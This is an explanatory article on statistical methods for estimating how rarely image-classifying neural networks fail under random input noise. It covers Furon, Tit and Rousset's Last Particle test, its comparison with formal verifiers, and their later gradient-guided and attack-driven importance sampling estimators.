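# Teddy Furon and Karim Tit on the statistical assessment of neural network robustness

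## Before 2021: proving a network correct or counting its failures

Teddy Furon and Mathias Rousset are researchers at the Rennes centre of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Karim Tit was their doctoral student from 2021 to 2024 and worked partly at the defence company Thales. Together they studied how likely a trained neural network is to give a wrong answer when random noise corrupts its input, a probability that may be one in a billion or far less. Their work was part of SAIDA (Security of AI for Defense Applications), a research chair led by Furon and funded by the French research agency ANR and the defence innovation agency AID. ANR's project record, *Security of AI for Defense Applications*, lists a grant of 590,440 euros over 48 months from August 2020. Furon's 2021 slides, *SAIDA*, also list Thales, Airbus, Naval Group and the French arms procurement agency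 among the chair's supporters.

### One image and its corrupted copies

A classifier is a function that turns an input into one number per possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest number. For example, a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, might be given a clear image of a 7. It computes ten numbers, and the one for "7" is the highest. Random noise then makes each pixel lighter or darker by at most some amount ε, with all changes in that range equally likely. This defines a noise model, written $\pi_0$, which is a probability distribution over corrupted versions of this one image. The user chooses the noise model, and could instead use Gaussian noise on each pixel. The choice matters because a network can classify well under one kind of noise and badly under another.

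Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, define failure through a single number, the score function:

$$h(x)=\max_{k\neq c} f_k(x)-f_c(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the network's output for class $k$, and $c$ is the right class. Suppose a corrupted 7 gets an output of 9 for "7" and 6 for "1", the closest rival. Then $h=-3$ and the network is still correct. If a different draw of noise lifts the output for "1" to 9.5, then $h=0.5$ and the network has failed. The violation probability is the chance that a random draw from the noise model ends this way:

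$$p=\pi_0\big(h(X)>0\big)$$

Each value of $p$ applies to only one image, one network and one noise model. A network with $p=10^{-12}$ on this image of a 7 may well have $p=10^{-2}$ on the next one.

The violation probability $p$ measures corruption robustness, which is how reliably the network keeps its correct output under random noise. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst alteration allowed, the one an attacker would pick. A tiny pocket of failing images is enough to destroy adversarial robustness, but $p$ stays negligible because random noise almost never produces those images. The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) draw two classifiers around the same input. The first has its nearest failing point further away, so an attacker has to alter the input more, but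 a larger share of the surrounding region fails, so random noise causes more errors. The distinction matters in practice to a defence customer, and Furon reserves "robustness" in his slides for innocuous disturbances and "security" for malicious ones.

### Proofs, and how they end undecided

Before 2021, most researchers working on certification tried to determine whether any image in the neighbourhood of the 7 makes the network fail. A method for doing this is sound if it never certifies a network that fails on such an image, and complete if it certifies every network that doesn't. Either standard is trivial to meet alone, since a method that certifies everything is complete and one that certifies nothing is sound.

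Attacks take the least computation. An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) computes which small pixel changes raise $h$ fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats without leaving the allowed neighbourhood. If $h$ turns positive, the resulting image proves that the network can fail there. If it doesn't, the result shows very little, because a better attack might have succeeded. Certifying every network that survives an attack is therefore unsound, although it is complete, since a network with no failing inputs always survives.

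Exact verification aims to meet both standards. It is difficult because of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number through unchanged ("on") and replaces a negative one with zero ("off"). Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a classical algorithm for systems of linear constraints, so that it rarely has to check every pattern. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when several repairs of the same ReLU have failed to resolve the inconsistency.

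The procedure is sound and complete in theory. Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, by showing how to rewrite any formula from 3-SAT, a hard logic problem, as a ReLU network. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in reasonable time, so in practice any exact solver will take too long on some networks.

Katz and colleagues tested the solver on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had only 300 ReLUs. The solver proved one safety property for 41 of them, which took about four and a half days of computation in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Around one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for the smallest neighbourhood and about four hours for one ten times as wide. They acknowledge that the implementation does not strictly guarantee soundness, because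 it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and so makes rounding errors. Researchers still build on the approach, for instance in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), but at the time image classifiers with millions of units were far too large for it.

Convex relaxation gives up completeness to gain speed. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, a system built at ETH Zurich that handles the whole neighbourhood of the image in one pass. Trying the images one at a time is infeasible, since a 784-pixel image with just two possible values per pixel already has $2^{784}$ versions. DeepPoly instead computes, layer by layer, bounds that contain every value each unit can take. At a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive, it has to approximate. If the input lies between −2 and 2, the true output follows a bent line, which DeepPoly replaces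 with the region above $y=0$ and below $y=0.5x+1$. That region contains all the real outputs and some impossible ones, and the impossible ones accumulate from layer to layer.

If the correct class still scores highest everywhere in the enlarged set, the network has no failing input in the neighbourhood, and the proof accounts for rounding errors. If it doesn't, the cause may be a real failing image or only the enlargement, and the analysis can't distinguish between them. On a convolutional MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Singh and colleagues verified 97 per cent of the test images at a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 43 per cent at 0.3. We can't tell from these percentages how much of the drop is due to real fragility and how much to loose bounds. ERAN, the toolset that includes DeepPoly, can pass the difficult cases to an exact optimiser, but this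 brings back the problem of timeouts.

### The price of counting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that the yes-or-no question is the wrong one for many applications. A large network that classifies objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly fail on some input, and its manufacturer needs to know how often. Most applications also tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that $p$ is below a critical probability $p_c$ that the user sets in advance, while keeping the chance of certifying a network with $p$ above $p_c$ under a significance level α.

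Crude Monte Carlo is the obvious way to do this: draw corrupted images from the noise model, run the network on each, and count the share that fail. It needs no access to the network's internals, and it works for any architecture. Suppose that $n$ draws produce no failure at all. If $p$ were exactly $p_c$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p_c)^n$, or very nearly $e^{-np_c}$. Setting this equal to α gives the number of draws required:

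$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p_c}$$

For $p_c=10^{-6}$ and α = 0.01, that is 4.6 million draws. Baluta and colleagues report about 0.003 seconds per draw on large image classifiers, so the test would take nearly four hours for a single image. At $p_c=10^{-9}$ it would take 160 days. Estimating $p$ takes more draws than bounding it. The relative error of the estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$, so estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million draws.

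### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues got around this cost with importance splitting, a technique that dates back to particle physics around 1950. It reaches the rare event through a ladder of intermediate levels $-\infty=L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$ of the score function, and writes the violation probability as a product:

$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(h(X)\ge L_k \,\big|\, h(X)\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

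If each factor is about one tenth, a one-in-a-million failure is only six levels away, and a modest sample suffices to estimate each factor.

The algorithm starts with $N$ corrupted images from the noise model and computes their scores. It sets the first level so that the top tenth pass, then replaces the rest with copies of those that passed. Copies add no information, so the algorithm applies a long series of Metropolis-Hastings moves to each one. For uniform noise, a move proposes a small random change and accepts it only if the new image stays inside the neighbourhood and above the current level. After enough moves, the copies differ from one another and behave like fresh draws from the noise model, restricted to images above that level. The algorithm then sets a higher level. If the network has no failing input, the levels would keep rising towards zero indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues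 made the algorithm stop and return zero once the running estimate drops below a preset $P_{\min}$.

To test against known answers, their main experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties already settled by formal verification, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. They ran importance splitting with $N=10{,}000$ samples and 1,000 moves per sample at each level, and compared it with crude Monte Carlo on $10^{10}$ draws. Both methods returned zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 others, while crude Monte Carlo missed the 8 whose violations were rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, against about 3 minutes for crude Monte Carlo.

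This is good evidence that splitting finds rare failures, though in a space of only six dimensions. Webb and colleagues also tried image classifiers, up to a network with about two million parameters, and their estimates agreed with crude Monte Carlo when failures were common enough for both methods to work. For much rarer failures, they had no independent figure to check against. Images also needed more moves per sample as the number of pixels grew. The number of moves matters because the estimate is unbiased in theory when every renewed sample is a perfect draw, and a finite number of moves only approximates one. Rousset had helped to develop this theory in 2015 with Charles-Edouard Bréhier and Tony Lelièvre.

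The more serious gap is that Webb and colleagues give no bound α on the chance of certifying a network wrongly. The algorithm returns zero when its estimate falls below $P_{\min}$, but the estimate can be wrong and the true $p$ larger. This gap doesn't affect the violations it finds, since each one is proof of failure.

### A test with an error level

Baluta and colleagues returned to crude Monte Carlo to provide the missing guarantee in their tool, PROVERO. The user sets a threshold θ (the critical probability), a tolerance η and an error level δ. If $p$ is at most θ, the tool outputs "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$, and if $p$ exceeds $\theta+\eta$, it outputs "no" with at least the same probability. There is no guarantee on the output when $p$ lies between these two values.

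PROVERO needs fewer draws than plain counting because it tries rough tests first and narrows them towards θ only when they fail to decide. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true probability $p$ of 0.3, the standard bounds would require more than 55 million draws to estimate $p$ precisely enough to compare it with θ. PROVERO finishes after 4,246 draws, because 0.3 is so far above 0.1 that a rough test against a higher threshold is enough to reject the network.

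They ran PROVERO on 38 networks, five of them large classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. ERAN timed out on all five, whereas PROVERO reached an answer on more than 98 per cent of the cases within its limit of 2,000 seconds each. On the smaller MNIST networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the perturbation passed 0.05. (They used one of ERAN's other relaxations there, since DeepPoly ran out of memory on their machine.) The comparison is a little unfair to ERAN, which tries to prove that no failing input exists, a harder task than showing that failures are uncommon, as PROVERO does. Baluta and colleagues call their procedure sound, meaning that its answers are rarely wrong about the threshold. It is unsound in the strict sense, because a network with $p=10^{-5}$ has failing inputs but would normally still pass.

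The thresholds were also not very demanding. They ranged from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$, and the strictest came with a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, ten times the threshold. A "yes" in that setting rules out only violation probabilities above about 0.0011, or roughly one failure in 900 corrupted images. That may be fine for a digit reader, but it is a weak assurance for an aircraft. Going much lower was impractical because, as Tit and colleagues point out, the number of network calls grows in proportion to $1/p_c$. They proposed keeping the hypothesis test but replacing its crude sampling with a form of importance splitting, the Last Particle algorithm.

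## 2021: a test for very small failure probabilities

The Last Particle algorithm comes from digital watermarking, which hides an owner's mark inside a film or a song. A watermark detector must almost never raise an alarm on an unmarked file. Manufacturers had claimed a false alarm probability of $10^{-12}$, which was too small for anyone to check by counting false alarms. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) designed the algorithm to estimate probabilities this small, in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*. A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, much as a classifier fails when $h$ passes zero, so Tit and colleagues could use the method almost unchanged. Furon already knew the method well because he had commented on the first draft of the 2011 paper.

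### The algorithm

The user sets the critical probability $p_c$, the significance level α and a number $N$ of particles. A particle is one corrupted copy of the image. These three choices determine a maximum number of steps, $m$, which the program computes in advance. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $N$ corrupted images from the noise model and compute their scores.
2. Take the lowest of the $N$ scores as the new level, $L_k$.
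3. If this level is positive, stop and refuse the certificate.
4. Otherwise discard the lowest-scoring image, replace it with a fresh one that scores above $L_k$, and return to step 2.

The program certifies the network if it completes $m$ levels without a refusal. With $N=2$, for example, two noisy copies of a 7 might score −3.1 and −2.4. The level becomes −3.1, and the program replaces the first copy with a new one that scores, say, −1.9. The next level is −2.4, which is now the lowest score.

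The method refuses a certificate only when the lowest score is positive, which means the network misclassifies every particle. Every refusal therefore comes with actual failing images, and the method always certifies a network with $p=0$. This makes it complete, however badly step 4 works, but like PROVERO it is unsound in the strict sense.

Last Particle replaces a single image at each level, not most of the sample as Webb and colleagues did. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that replacing one particle at a time gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation when $N$ is large and every new particle is a perfect draw.

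### Making a fresh particle

Step 4 is the hard part. As in the method of Webb and colleagues, the program copies one of the surviving particles at random and alters the copy. For standard Gaussian noise, each alteration is

$$x'=\frac{x+sW}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

where $W$ is new Gaussian noise and $s$ sets the size of the move. The division keeps the variance at 1, so if $x$ follows the noise model, $x'$ does too. The move is also reversible, meaning that going from $x$ to $x'$ is exactly as likely as going from $x'$ to $x$. If $x'$ scores above the level, it takes the place of $x$. Otherwise the program rejects it and keeps $x$. It makes $t$ such attempts, each of which costs one call to the network.

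The copy already follows the right distribution before the first move, so the moves only have to make it independent of the particle it came from. The program accepts most moves when $s$ is small, but the image hardly changes, and it rejects most moves when $s$ is large. Tit and colleagues adjust $s$ during the run to keep the rejection rate roughly constant.

This move works only for Gaussian noise, so other noise models need a change of variables, a standard technique in structural reliability engineering. The particles remain Gaussian vectors $G$, and the program converts each one into an image before calling the network. For uniform noise of at most ε per pixel around the original image $x_o$, the conversion is $x_o+\varepsilon(2\Phi(G)-1)$. Here Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, turns each coordinate into a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.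 For uniform noise in a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the program draws two more coordinates than there are pixels, scales the vector to length ε, drops the extra two coordinates and adds the rest to $x_o$.

### Why the levels are predictable

Let $\Lambda(\ell)=-\log\pi_0(h(X)>\ell)$, where log is the natural logarithm. As the level $\ell$ rises towards zero, $\Lambda(\ell)$ grows from 0 to $-\log p$. Guyader and colleagues proved that the values $\Lambda(L_1),\Lambda(L_2),\dots$ are distributed like the arrival times of a Poisson process of rate $N$, so the gaps between them are independent and exponentially distributed with mean $1/N$.

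The proof starts with a random image from the noise model. The share of all corrupted images that score higher than it is uniform between 0 and 1, so minus the logarithm of this share is exponential with mean 1. The lowest-scoring of $N$ particles has the smallest of $N$ such values, and the smallest of $N$ independent exponentials is exponential with mean $1/N$. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, once the program has replaced that particle, the values of all $N$ particles, measured from the new level, are again independent exponentials with mean 1, and the same argument applies to the next step. The argument requires only that the scores have a continuous distribution, which rules out ties, so the network's architecture and the number of pixels make no difference.

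The network gets its certificate if the $m$-th level is still below zero, which means that the $m$-th arrival comes before time $-\log p$. That arrival time follows a Gamma distribution with shape $m$ and rate $N$, so

$$P(\text{certify})=P\big(\Gamma(m,N)<-\log p\big)=\frac{1}{(m-1)!}\int_0^{-N\log p}u^{m-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

(The 2021 paper prints the exponent as $m$, a slip.) This chance falls as $p$ rises, so among all the networks that should fail the test, the one with $p$ exactly equal to $p_c$ is the most likely to pass. The program picks $m$ so that this network passes with probability α. A good approximation is

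$$m\approx\tfrac14\Big(z+\sqrt{z^2-4N\log p_c}\Big)^2$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability α. The number of steps therefore grows only with $\log(1/p_c)$.

### The price of two particles

With $p_c=10^{-30}$ and α = 0.01, Tit and colleagues need $m=167$ steps for $N=2$ and $m=1470$ for $N=20$, each multiplied by $t$. Crude Monte Carlo would take $4.6\times10^{30}$ draws. Using two particles instead of twenty takes much less computation but makes the test less discriminating. In the table below, everything except $m$ is calculated from the theorem.

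| $p_c=10^{-30}$, α = 0.01 | $N=2$ | $N=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps $m$ | 167 | 1,470 |
| Maximum network calls at $t=40$, after the first draws | 6,680 | 58,800 |
| Value of $p$ with an even chance of a certificate | about $10^{-36}$ | about $10^{-32}$ |
| Relative standard deviation of the estimate at $p=10^{-30}$ | about 30 million | about 5.5 |

A network with $p=10^{-33}$ is a thousand times better than the user demanded. It would pass about nine times in ten with $N=20$ but only about one time in eight with $N=2$. Tit and colleagues accept this because such a network does have failing inputs, so refusing it is strictly correct. But a user who only needs $p$ below $10^{-30}$ may find the test too strict.

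The last row of the table concerns a different use of the algorithm, which is estimating $p$. If it takes $M$ steps to reach a failure, then $(1-1/N)^M$ is an unbiased estimate of $p$, with relative variance $p^{-1/N}-1$. With two particles, each step halves the estimate. At $p=10^{-30}$ an average run takes 138 steps and gives $2^{-138}$, or about $3\times10^{-42}$, which is more than eleven orders of magnitude too low. The estimate is right on average only because a very few short runs give enormous overestimates. Reducing the relative error to 10 per cent would take about 6,900 particles. So $N=2$ is enough for a yes-or-no decision, but the estimate that the program outputs with each refusal is useless.

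Tit and colleagues estimate that Last Particle makes four orders of magnitude fewer calls than the method of Webb and colleagues, comparing that method's $N\approx1000$ and $t\approx1000$ with their own $N\approx2$ and $t\approx50$. But this figure is for one iteration, and Last Particle needs more iterations. To reach $10^{-30}$ in levels of one tenth, Webb and colleagues' method needs 30 levels and 30 million calls. Last Particle needs 8,350 calls, about 3,600 times fewer. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the smaller $N$ and $t$. At equal settings, Last Particle would make about twice as many calls but give a more precise estimate. The error formula justifies the small $N$ but not the small $t$.

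### A guarantee that depends on t

According to its abstract, the 2021 paper gives guarantees that are "non-asymptotic w.r.t. sample size". This is correct for the number of particles, $N$, and it is a real advance, because the formula is as exact for two particles as for two thousand. But the theorem assumes that each fresh particle is independent of the others, and a finite number of moves only approximates this. Guyader and colleagues acknowledged the gap by calling the version they analysed "idealized", and Bréhier and colleagues, including Rousset, also pointed it out.

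Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of the levels approaches the Gamma distribution exponentially fast as $t$ grows, if the moves can reach every region with some minimum probability. They acknowledge that their error formulas hold only in the limit of large $t$. A user can't work out from this result how large $t$ has to be for a particular network, so in practice α is a target and the true error rate could be higher.

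Poor mixing can easily produce false certificates. Suppose the score has two separate peaks in the neighbourhood of the image, a broad one that stays below zero and a narrow one that rises above it. If both particles are on the broad peak and the moves are too small to reach the other, the levels rise slowly towards the top of the broad peak until the $m$ steps run out, and the program certifies the network even though it fails on the narrow peak. A run of rejections has a similar effect, because when the program rejects all $t$ moves, the "fresh" particle is an exact copy of a survivor, but the step still counts towards $m$.

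Two particles make this worse, because there is only one survivor to copy and both particles soon descend from the same image. Walter (2014), who presents a parallel version of the algorithm in *Moving Particles*, recommends at least ten. Walter also avoids copying a particle that descends from the one just discarded. When there is no alternative, a step counts only if the program has accepted at least one move. However, in Walter's tests the number of steps followed the Poisson law well even for small $N$.

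Guyader and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a modest number of moves can be enough. In a 20-dimensional watermarking problem with a known answer, $p=4.7\times10^{-11}$, they used 20 moves per particle, and the spread of their estimates matched the theory with as few as ten particles. They attributed this to "an extremely regular situation" and expected worse results in less regular cases. Tit and colleagues also checked their error curves over 1,000 runs, but with a linear score and Gaussian noise. A program can draw fresh particles exactly in that setting, so the runs confirm the formulas but don't test the moves.

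### ACAS Xu and the nine disagreements

The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks offer a harder test, because formal verification can settle most cases. Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle with ERAN, which here combined DeepPoly with an exact optimiser, on 225 cases (45 networks and five safety properties). They set $N=2$, $t=40$ and $p_c=10^{-50}$. Furon (2024) gives α = 0.05 in the lecture slides *Security of AI/ML*.

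| | ERAN certified | ERAN refused | ERAN undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Particle certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Last Particle refused | 0 | 103 | 4 |

ERAN left six cases undecided, either because it reached the 600-second limit or because its optimiser returned an error status. Last Particle settled four of them by finding violations. The other two have only a statistical certificate. On a laptop, Last Particle was also faster on average for four of the five properties.

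The most informative part of the experiment is the nine cases that Last Particle certified in disagreement with ERAN. Tit and colleagues attribute them to a critical probability that was still too high. If they are right, failures exist in these cases but have a probability below $10^{-50}$, and the test worked as designed.

That is hard to believe. The decisions were identical in all ten runs, and by the theorem ten certificates out of ten are likely only if $p$ is around $10^{-60}$ or less. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so if the noise is uniform, a failing pocket of that probability with the same proportions as the whole region would be a trillionth as wide as the region along each axis. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, can't resolve such small differences, and it would be surprising if ERAN had found nine of these pockets. Bad luck is also a poor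 explanation, because a network with $p$ above $p_c$ would pass ten times in a row with probability at most $0.05^{10}$, or about $10^{-13}$.

Both calculations assume that the particles are independent, and the most likely explanation is that they weren't. Forty moves may have been too few to get from the safe parts of the region to the failing ones. Some of ERAN's refusals could also be wrong, because of numerical tolerances in the optimiser. Rerunning the nine cases with a much larger $t$ would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a false certificate rate of 9 in 112, on problems ERAN could decide, is a better guide to the reliability of these settings than the nominal α.

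### MNIST and ImageNet

On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle only with DeepPoly, on four networks from the ERAN benchmark. They used uniform noise and set $N=2$, $t=40$ and $p_c=10^{-35}$.

| Maximum change per pixel | Certified by DeepPoly | Certified by Last Particle | Time, DeepPoly | Time, Last Particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
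| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 s | 1.0 s |

The results in the last row aren't directly comparable, because DeepPoly certifies an image only if it can rule out every failing input, while Last Particle certifies it if failures appear rarer than about $10^{-35}$. The 63-point gap includes images whose failures are real but rare, images with no failures for which DeepPoly's bounds were too loose, and possibly some false certificates of the kind suspected on ACAS Xu.

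A threshold of $10^{-35}$ is also much less strict here than it sounds. In 784 dimensions, a box nine tenths as wide as the neighbourhood in every pixel fills only about $10^{-36}$ of the neighbourhood's volume. Failures could fill that entire box and the network would still pass, so the certificate gives very little assurance against attacks.

The ImageNet experiment used 100 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks, MobileNet and ResNet50, with $p_c=10^{-15}$ and $t=20$. At a maximum change of 0.02 per pixel, the test certified 81 per cent of the images for ResNet50 and 71 per cent for MobileNet. At 0.06, it certified 59 and 50 per cent. It needed an average of between 1,037 and 1,537 network calls per image, which took about 15 to 34 seconds on a data-centre GPU. With α = 0.05, the value Furon also gives for this experiment, crude Monte Carlo would need about $3\times10^{15}$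 calls.

It is unclear whether the certificates are right, because there was no verifier to compare them with. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, yet Tit and colleagues used half as many moves as they had on MNIST, whereas Webb and colleagues had used more for larger images. However, Guyader and colleagues point out that in high dimensions a region of tiny probability can still be very wide, so large moves may continue to succeed. They called this the "blessing of dimensionality", but they saw it in 20 dimensions, with a smooth, simple score.

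### The two stated limits

Tit and colleagues name two limitations of their method. The first is that the algorithm is sequential. Each step starts from the result of the last one, so the algorithm makes little use of a GPU's ability to evaluate many images at once. Their code gets around this by testing several original images in parallel. Walter had already shown how to parallelise a single test. In the ideal case, the particles don't influence one another, so separate groups can run on separate processors and the user adds up their steps, although with only two particles there is almost nothing to divide.

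The second limitation is that the algorithm uses the network as a black box, so it proposes random changes without any information about whether they will raise or lower the score. Most users who test their own network can also compute the gradient of the score, which gives the direction of steepest increase. Furon estimates that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary calls to the network. Tit and colleagues suggested using the gradient to guide the moves, so that fewer would be needed.

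## 2023 and 2024: using gradients and adversarial attacks to find failures

The gradient can save many moves, because most random changes to an image barely affect its score. In $n$ dimensions, a random step typically changes the score about $1/\sqrt n$ as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. This ratio is 1/28 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and about 1/390 for an ImageNet photograph. Measuring the gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take 785 calls to an MNIST network. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers.

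### Guided moves

In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) introduce an estimator of $p$ that uses the gradient and that they describe as highly efficient. Their aim had also changed. They argue that critical applications need an accurate value of $p$, not only a decision on whether it is below $p_c$.

A program that only followed the gradient would be an attack. It would soon find a failing image but would not show how common such images are. To estimate $p$, the program also has to keep its particles correctly distributed. Two existing techniques, Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, can do this, and in 2021 Tit and colleagues had named them as their next step.

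The Langevin version is the simpler of the two. It needs a smooth target, because a hard level like those of Last Particle only accepts or rejects an image and gives no slope to follow. The usual solution is to replace the levels with a sequence of distributions:

$$\pi_k(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{-\lambda_kV(x)},\qquad V(x)=\max(0,-h(x))$$

$V$ is zero for a failing image, and otherwise measures how far the score is below zero. With $\lambda_0=0$, the distribution is the noise model. As $\lambda_k$ grows, images far from failure become less likely. Buchholz, Chopin and Jacob describe such a scheme, called tempering, for Bayesian statistics. In their scheme, the program can choose the sequence of $\lambda_k$ as it runs.

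For standard Gaussian noise, with the original image at zero, a move from an image that doesn't yet fail is

$$x'=x+\tfrac{s^2}{2}\big(\lambda_k\nabla h(x)-x\big)+sW$$

The gradient term pushes the image towards failure, $-x$ pulls it back towards the original, and $W$ is fresh noise. An accept-or-reject step then corrects for the finite size of the move. The violation probability is again a product of factors that are easy to estimate:

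$$p=\pi_K\big(h(X)>0\big)\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E_{\pi_k}\Big[e^{-(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k)V(X)}\Big]$$

Each expectation is an average over the current particles, and $\pi_K(h(X)>0)$ is the share of the final particles that fail.

A guided move takes two or three times as much computation as an unguided one, so it saves computation only if it reduces the number of moves by more than that factor. Gradients also provide only local information. If the score has a broad peak below zero and a narrow one above it, guided moves climb the broad peak sooner but are hardly more likely to find the narrow one.

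### Sampling around the nearest failure

Importance sampling avoids the climb by drawing samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then weighting each sample to correct for the change in distribution. Reliability engineers have used it since two papers introduced it to their field in 1983, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022). One version centres the samples on the most probable failure point, $x^*$, assuming that most of the failure probability lies close to it. For standard Gaussian noise, $x^*$ is the failing input nearest the centre.

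The program adds $x^*$ to ordinary Gaussian noise and runs the network on the result. A sample that doesn't fail counts as zero. A failing sample $x$ counts as the ratio of its density under the original noise to its density under the shifted noise, which is

$$w(x)=\exp\!\Big(-x\cdot x^*+\tfrac12|x^*|^2\Big)$$

The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of $p$.

Suppose the boundary between correct and failing images is flat and lies 6 standard deviations from the original image. Then $p$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds 6, which is $9.9\times10^{-10}$. After the shift, the boundary runs through the centre of the samples, so half of them fail. A failing sample on the boundary has a weight of $e^{-18}$, about $1.5\times10^{-8}$, and one a standard deviation further out has a weight 400 times smaller.

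The relative variance of one draw is $e^{36}\,\Phi(-12)/p^2-1$, or about 6.9. Around 690 draws are therefore enough to estimate this one-in-a-billion probability to within 10 per cent, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need 100 billion. Last Particle would need about 2,100 particles and, with $t=40$, 1.7 million calls, according to the variance formula of the previous section. Knowing where the failures are thus greatly reduces the number of calls, although these figures leave out the computation needed to find $x^*$.

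They also connect corruption robustness with adversarial robustness. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and the failing image nearest to our 7 is at a distance of 0.6, the boundary is 6 standard deviations away. Typical noise moves the image by 2.8, nearly five times the distance an attacker needs, but almost always in a harmless direction.

### Why engineers' shortcuts struggle with images

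Once $x^*$ is known, there is an even cheaper option. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the true boundary with the flat one that touches it at $x^*$, and takes

$$p\approx\Phi\big(-|x^*|\big)$$

The first-order reliability method (FORM) needs no sampling. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes it as a standard solution in structural reliability, mainly because it takes little computation. FORM is exact when the failure boundary is flat.

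FORM is poorly suited to image classifiers because slight curvature in hundreds of directions adds up. Suppose the boundary for an MNIST image is still 6 standard deviations away at its nearest point, but curves like a sphere with a radius of 1,000. In two or three dimensions, this curvature would be negligible. With 784 pixels, FORM overestimates $p$ about twelvefold if the failing images are inside the sphere, and underestimates it about tenfold if they are outside.

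The second-order method (SORM) corrects for curvature using second derivatives at $x^*$. A 784-pixel image requires about 300,000 distinct second derivatives, and a CIFAR-10 image, a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, requires 4.7 million. A more basic problem is that, for ReLU networks under Gaussian noise, SORM with exact derivatives gives the same answer as FORM. The boundary of these networks is flat except where its pieces join at angles, so the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

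*Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023) points out that both methods can also fail when there are several failure regions. Engineers have often accepted these errors because each check of a bridge or an engine part may require a long simulation. A call to a neural network takes milliseconds, so there is much less reason to stop at FORM when a few thousand draws around the same point could correct its estimate.

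### An attack as the search method

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use an adversarial attack to find the vulnerable region and then sample there. Many attacks search for the failing image closest to the original, which is the same problem as finding $x^*$ under Gaussian noise. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2017), for example, minimises the distance plus a penalty for images that don't yet fail, and adjusts the size of the penalty until the image lies just beyond the boundary. PGD is a less natural choice because it searches for any failure within a fixed distance.

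Furon's group had earlier borrowed in the opposite direction. In 2020 it published an attack called Boundary Projection, whose final stage, as Furon acknowledges, takes its inspiration from a reliability algorithm that Rackwitz and Fiessler published in 1978. The engineers' algorithm treats the score as linear around the current point $x_k$ and jumps to the point on the resulting flat boundary that is nearest the centre:

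$$x_{k+1}=\frac{\nabla h(x_k)\cdot x_k-h(x_k)}{|\nabla h(x_k)|^2}\,\nabla h(x_k)$$

If the boundary is flat, one jump is enough. Boundary Projection first takes steps of increasing size to leave the correct class as quickly as possible. It then moves along the boundary, reducing the distance when the image is misclassified and raising the score when it isn't. Furon reports that it reaches its best performance within about 50 iterations. Such an attack would therefore add only 100 to 150 calls to the 690 draws of the flat example.

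Tit and Furon compared their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling. The cross-entropy method looks for a good sampling distribution without an attack by repeatedly drawing samples, keeping those with the highest scores and fitting a new distribution to them. From experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tit and Furon conclude that attack-driven sampling estimates $p$ accurately for a variety of models. They acknowledge that their method depends on how effective the attack is and can't handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet images. The 2021 test ran on ImageNet, so the 2024 method doesn't replace it.

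### When the attack misses

An attack can go wrong in two ways, and both tend to make the network look safer than it is.

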